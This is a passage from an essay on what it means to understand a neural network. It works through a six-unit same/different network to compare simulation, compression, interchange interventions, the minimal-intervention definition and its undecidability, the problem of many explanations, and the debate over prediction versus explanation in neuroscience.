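The proposed criteria are easier to compare on one small network, which answers a question psychologists put to animals. Given two pairs of objects, are the pairs alike in being "same" or "different"? People and chimpanzees can learn to answer this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a network for the task by hand, and a simplified version needs only six hidden units. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1:

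h₁ = relu(a − b),  h₂ = relu(b − a),  h₃ = relu(c − d),  h₄ = relu(d − c)

g₁ = relu(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),  g₂ = relu(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

y = g₁ + g₂

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 if a and b differ, and h₃ + h₄ is 1 if c and d differ. The output y is 1 if exactly one pair differs.

Anyone can simulate this network using its equations, but simulation is a weak criterion for understanding. Engineers can simulate every artificial network they train and still say they don't understand it. Predicting this network's output is no harder than simulating it, since a table with 16 rows gives the output for every input.

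Compression is a stricter test because it requires a description shorter than the table. The sentence "y is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1" passes. It is always right, but it doesn't specify which pairs of inputs the network compares, so it would be equally true of a network that compared a with c and b with d.

We can find out which comparison the network makes by mapping it to an algorithm and testing the mapping with an interchange intervention. We run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0) but set h₁ and h₂ to the values they have for (1, 0, 1, 0). The output changes from 0 to 1, as it should if h₁ and h₂ encode "a and b differ", which is true of the second input. If they encoded "a and c differ", which is false of both inputs, the output would have stayed at 0.

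Lazebnik's criterion for understanding a system is being able to repair it. Suppose h₂ breaks and always outputs 0. The network now gets four of the 16 inputs wrong, all with a = 0 and b = 1. Someone who knows what h₂ does can trace the errors to it, while someone who knows only the rule about odd numbers can tell that the answers are wrong but not where the fault is.

In 2015, Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli proposed that understanding a network means having simple, coarse-grained models that predict important aspects of its behaviour without simulating it in detail. Ideally, these models form a hierarchy, each predicting behaviour at its own level of detail. The odd-number rule, the comparison of pairs and the equations form such a hierarchy for the six-unit network. But the proposal doesn't specify how simple a model must be or which aspects of behaviour are important.

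### Understanding as the ability to change a system

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) turns Lazebnik's criterion into a formal definition. The system consists of nodes joined by one-way connections. At every time step, each node updates its stored value using that value, the values of the nodes that feed into it, and any outside input. Each intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step.

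Someone who claims to have reverse engineered the system must write a program of at most M bits. Given a desired kind of behaviour, the program must return the smallest set of interventions that produces it, or report that no set of L or fewer interventions does. It may first test up to Q sets of interventions on the system. The length limit prevents the program from storing an answer to every possible request, and the requirement to return the smallest set prevents it from replacing the whole system.

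One of their examples is a square grid of N × N nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal. To send the message to a node off the diagonal, the program has to find a shortest path from the diagonal to that node. It can do this by reducing the larger of the node's two coordinates until they are equal, which doesn't require a map of the grid. The memory needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

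The definition gives a less natural answer for the six-unit network. Suppose we want y to report only whether a and b differ. The obvious method is to silence h₃ and h₄, which takes two interventions. But one is enough, if we make g₁ compute

g₁ = h₁ + h₂ − relu(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

The last term cancels g₂, which leaves y = h₁ + h₂. The result is harder to follow than the network with two silent units, yet the definition requires it. The smallest change doesn't always show the most understanding. A surgeon has good reason to want as few implants as possible, but Gurushankar and Grover see no natural reason to look for minimal interventions in machine-learning networks.

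Their case for the definition comes from the brain's reward network, where surgeons already implant electrodes to treat severe depression and addiction. Neuroscientists know many of the regions involved and how they influence one another, but not the functions they compute. Suppose one group of neurons sends a signal of 10 to each of two regions, a second group weakens its effect, and we want both regions to end up at 5. If both regions subtract the second group's signal, that signal should be 5, and we can set it with one change at its source. If one region subtracts and the other divides, the first needs a signal of 5 and the second a signal of 2, so we may have to intervene in two places. Showing only that the second group weakens the response would not distinguish these cases.

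### Why no method works for every system

Gurushankar and Grover proved that no program can reverse engineer every system in this sense. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, such as accepting at least one input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a program A could reverse engineer any system. Given a system C, A could then find the fewest interventions that would make C accept at least one input. The answer would be zero if C already accepts one, and otherwise it would be one or more, or "no solution". A's answer would therefore always show whether C accepts at least one input, which Rice's theorem rules out. Allowing a description of unlimited length doesn't help, although the proof assumes that A can't try out interventions (Q = 0).

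The argument requires systems that can run any computer program, which they can do if each node can store infinitely many values. If each node can store only finitely many, the problem is decidable. This is the case for an artificial network on a real computer, which stores numbers with limited precision. The theorem also concerns a single method for all systems, and doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular one. For example, we can check any claim about the six-unit network's behaviour on 16 inputs.

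Practical limits are more serious. A hundred on-off units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, about 10³⁰, so nobody can check them all. The Transmitter's *Trading places* (2026) points to proofs that the number of interventions needed for a comprehensive account of a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. These proofs also concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to explain, as the network that adds by turning angles was.

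### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

A network small enough to check completely can still have too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the exclusive or of two inputs. They then listed its possible explanations and tested them by the field's usual standards.

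They first ran every possible part of the network, or circuit, by itself, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the units' activity. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and looking for where their steps might be in the network. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, in a total of 159 placements. This result is more worrying than the 85 circuits, because many of those circuits might fail if researchers also intervened on the parts left out, as with max(A, B), but the 159 placements had already passed a causal test.

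As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues couldn't list all the explanations of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

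### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions have a further weakness if researchers are allowed to translate the network's activity into new variables before they intervene. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit much like the following. Unit p detects whether a and b differ, but no other unit uses its output. Another unit, r, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies r.

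We can define a new variable, q = |p − r|. For every input, q is 1 exactly when c and d differ, and the output equals |p − q|. In terms of p and q, the circuit seems to compare two pairs. Suppose both are 0 and we change p to 1 while holding q at 0. Since q is |p − r|, r has to become 1 too, so the output changes from 0 to 1, as the pair algorithm predicts. But p has no effect on anything. The output changed because we had to change r to keep q at 0.

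Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it, if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The main conditions are that each layer's activity still identifies the input and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.

We can see why by building a translation with two parts, one for the algorithm's variable and one that identifies the whole input. A swap can create a combination that never occurs naturally, such as "a and b differ, and the input was (0, 0, 0, 0)". We can translate this combination back into any unused pattern of activity, so we choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The algorithm is then built into the translation, regardless of what the network does.

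Such translations can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this with language models on a task in which two people are introduced, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible enough translation, even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of tests.

### Narrowing the choice

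The most common reply is to allow only simple translations. Geiger and colleagues hold that any claim about which algorithm a network implements is relative to a set of permitted translations. In networks that had learned the task with two pairs, researchers couldn't find the pair algorithm in groups of individual units, but they found it after just rotating the axes of the activity space. In the language models Sutter and colleagues studied, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after a model had learned the task, roughly as we would hope.

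But some networks store information in ways that a linear translation can't separate. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol as a direction of activity, and its position in the sequence as the size of the activity along that direction.

Linear translations can also mislead, for the same reason that a patch along a diagonal can create a false effect. This can happen even if neither direction is normally silent. Suppose one direction in a language model's activity separates masculine from feminine subjects but has no effect on the output, while another separates singular from plural and determines the verb. Copying only a diagonal mixture of the two from "the woman" to "the man" can make the verb plural, so the verb seems to depend on gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found such false features when they used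 linear translations on language models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition.

Another reply is to require that an explanation generalise. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation had low accuracy on names it had not been trained on. The new cases have to differ from the training examples in a way that matters, because the same kind of translation did generalise to new examples that resembled the old ones.

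So far, the six-unit network's inputs have been 0 or 1, and "are a and b different?" has described h₁ + h₂ perfectly. For the input (3, 1, 5, 4), both pairs differ, so the pair algorithm predicts an output of 0. But h₁ + h₂ is 2 and h₃ + h₄ is 1, so y is 1. The network compares the sizes of the two gaps, which is equivalent to comparing "same" with "different" only when every gap is 0 or 1. This was true of all 16 original inputs, so no test with them could have distinguished the two descriptions.

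We could also accept that a network has several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to let us predict and control the network. I think this is right for descriptions at different levels, such as the clock algorithm and the more abstract one that covers both the clock and the pizza. But it doesn't justify keeping two descriptions that predict different results for an experiment nobody has run yet. Searching through many explanations also makes a false one more likely to fit by chance, as in the dead salmon's brain scan.

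### From an observation to a mechanism

These replies help us choose between finished explanations. Hu and colleagues examine the steps that lead to an explanation, and identify five points where researchers in both fields tend to conclude too much. The right-hand column shows how each step applies to the six-unit network.

| Step | Question | Six-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the object | Is a unit, a group, a circuit or a pattern of activity the right thing to study? | h₁ alone misses the case a = 0, b = 1, so study h₁ and h₂ together |
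| 2. Test for use | Does the network use the information we can decode? | Yes, because changing h₁ and h₂ changes y |
| 3. Find the role | Which operation does the part perform? | Inputs above 1 show that it measures a gap |
| 4. Find the organisation | How do the parts depend on one another? | Changing h₁ leaves h₃ and h₄ alone, so the gaps are separate until g₁ and g₂ compare them |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | Does the account hold in other conditions and other networks? | Unknown until we train other networks on the task |

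Researchers may have to return to the first of these steps after the fifth. Before any of them, they have to ask how much a result depends on the method of measurement. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model often disagree about individual features, yet the larger subspaces that the features occupy can be reproducible. In that case, the subspace may be better to study than the feature. Similarly, a language model's algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change.

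The steps don't guarantee a unique answer, and Hu and colleagues give no rule for when to stop, but the steps make it easier to see what a given experiment has left open. *Position* (2026) makes the related demand that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that patching has not activated a normally dormant circuit.

### Is accurate prediction enough?

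Some neuroscientists doubt that they need explanations of this kind. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Gessell recalls a remark by Jack Gallant, who is known for decoding pictures from brain scans: "I don't care about explaining anything. All I care about is predicting."

The best argument for this position is that the brain may have no simple explanation. The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity* (2025) argues that findings from tightly controlled experiments are unlikely to generalise, because nobody can control every relevant variable in a system shaped by a lifetime of experience. The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that improve with more computing power have tended to beat solutions designed for particular problems. Sutton concluded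 that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. If some skills can't be compressed, as Lillicrap and Kording argued, researchers who insist on short descriptions of them may never find any.

Neural foundation models, which are large predictive networks trained on recordings from many animals, can partly generalise to other animals, brain areas and tasks, according to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* (2026). They have helped researchers use neural activity alone to predict which area of the mouse visual system a neuron came from and to distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell. Doctors might one day use them to choose which neurons to stimulate, even if no one understood the reasons for the choice.

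In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), Anthony Zador takes this practical argument seriously before replying to it. The two main US science agencies have combined budgets of over $50 billion, about 250 times that of the national arts endowment, and Zador doubts that the public pays so much more for science because it finds understanding beautiful. If predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain and stimulation that suppresses seizures, most people will probably be satisfied.

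Zador replies that a model can predict accurately without having learned the principle behind its predictions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to infer the forces between the bodies, its results were nonsense and implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. Newton's theory was at first barely more accurate than the system of circles upon circles it replaced, but its one law also covered falling apples and the tides.

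*Trading places*, by the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, argues that a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds after an intervention. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use a patient's headaches to predict that the Parkinson's symptoms will improve. But treating the headaches would not bring those symptoms back, because the headaches don't cause the improvement. A prediction that holds after an intervention still doesn't reveal the mechanism by itself, because researchers have to measure and manipulate the parts to learn which predictions survive which interventions.

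Models of neural activity can fail in the way Gershman and Zador describe. In 2020 Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data from systems they knew. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* reports that the models that predicted best were sometimes the furthest from the true system.

Someone who favours prediction can answer that the models should also be trained on interventions, which would remove much of the disagreement. But for the six-unit network, a table of outputs would have to grow from 16 rows to 64 × 16 = 1,024 to remain correct when any combination of the units is silent. It would still have no entry for (3, 1, 5, 4) or for a unit that is too strong instead of silent. The seven equations cover all of these cases. A good enough table may be all that doctors need for a treatment whose future patients closely resemble past ones. For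 a kind of stimulation that nobody has tried, they need a model that has captured what the equations capture, and the orbit experiment shows that accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model has done so.
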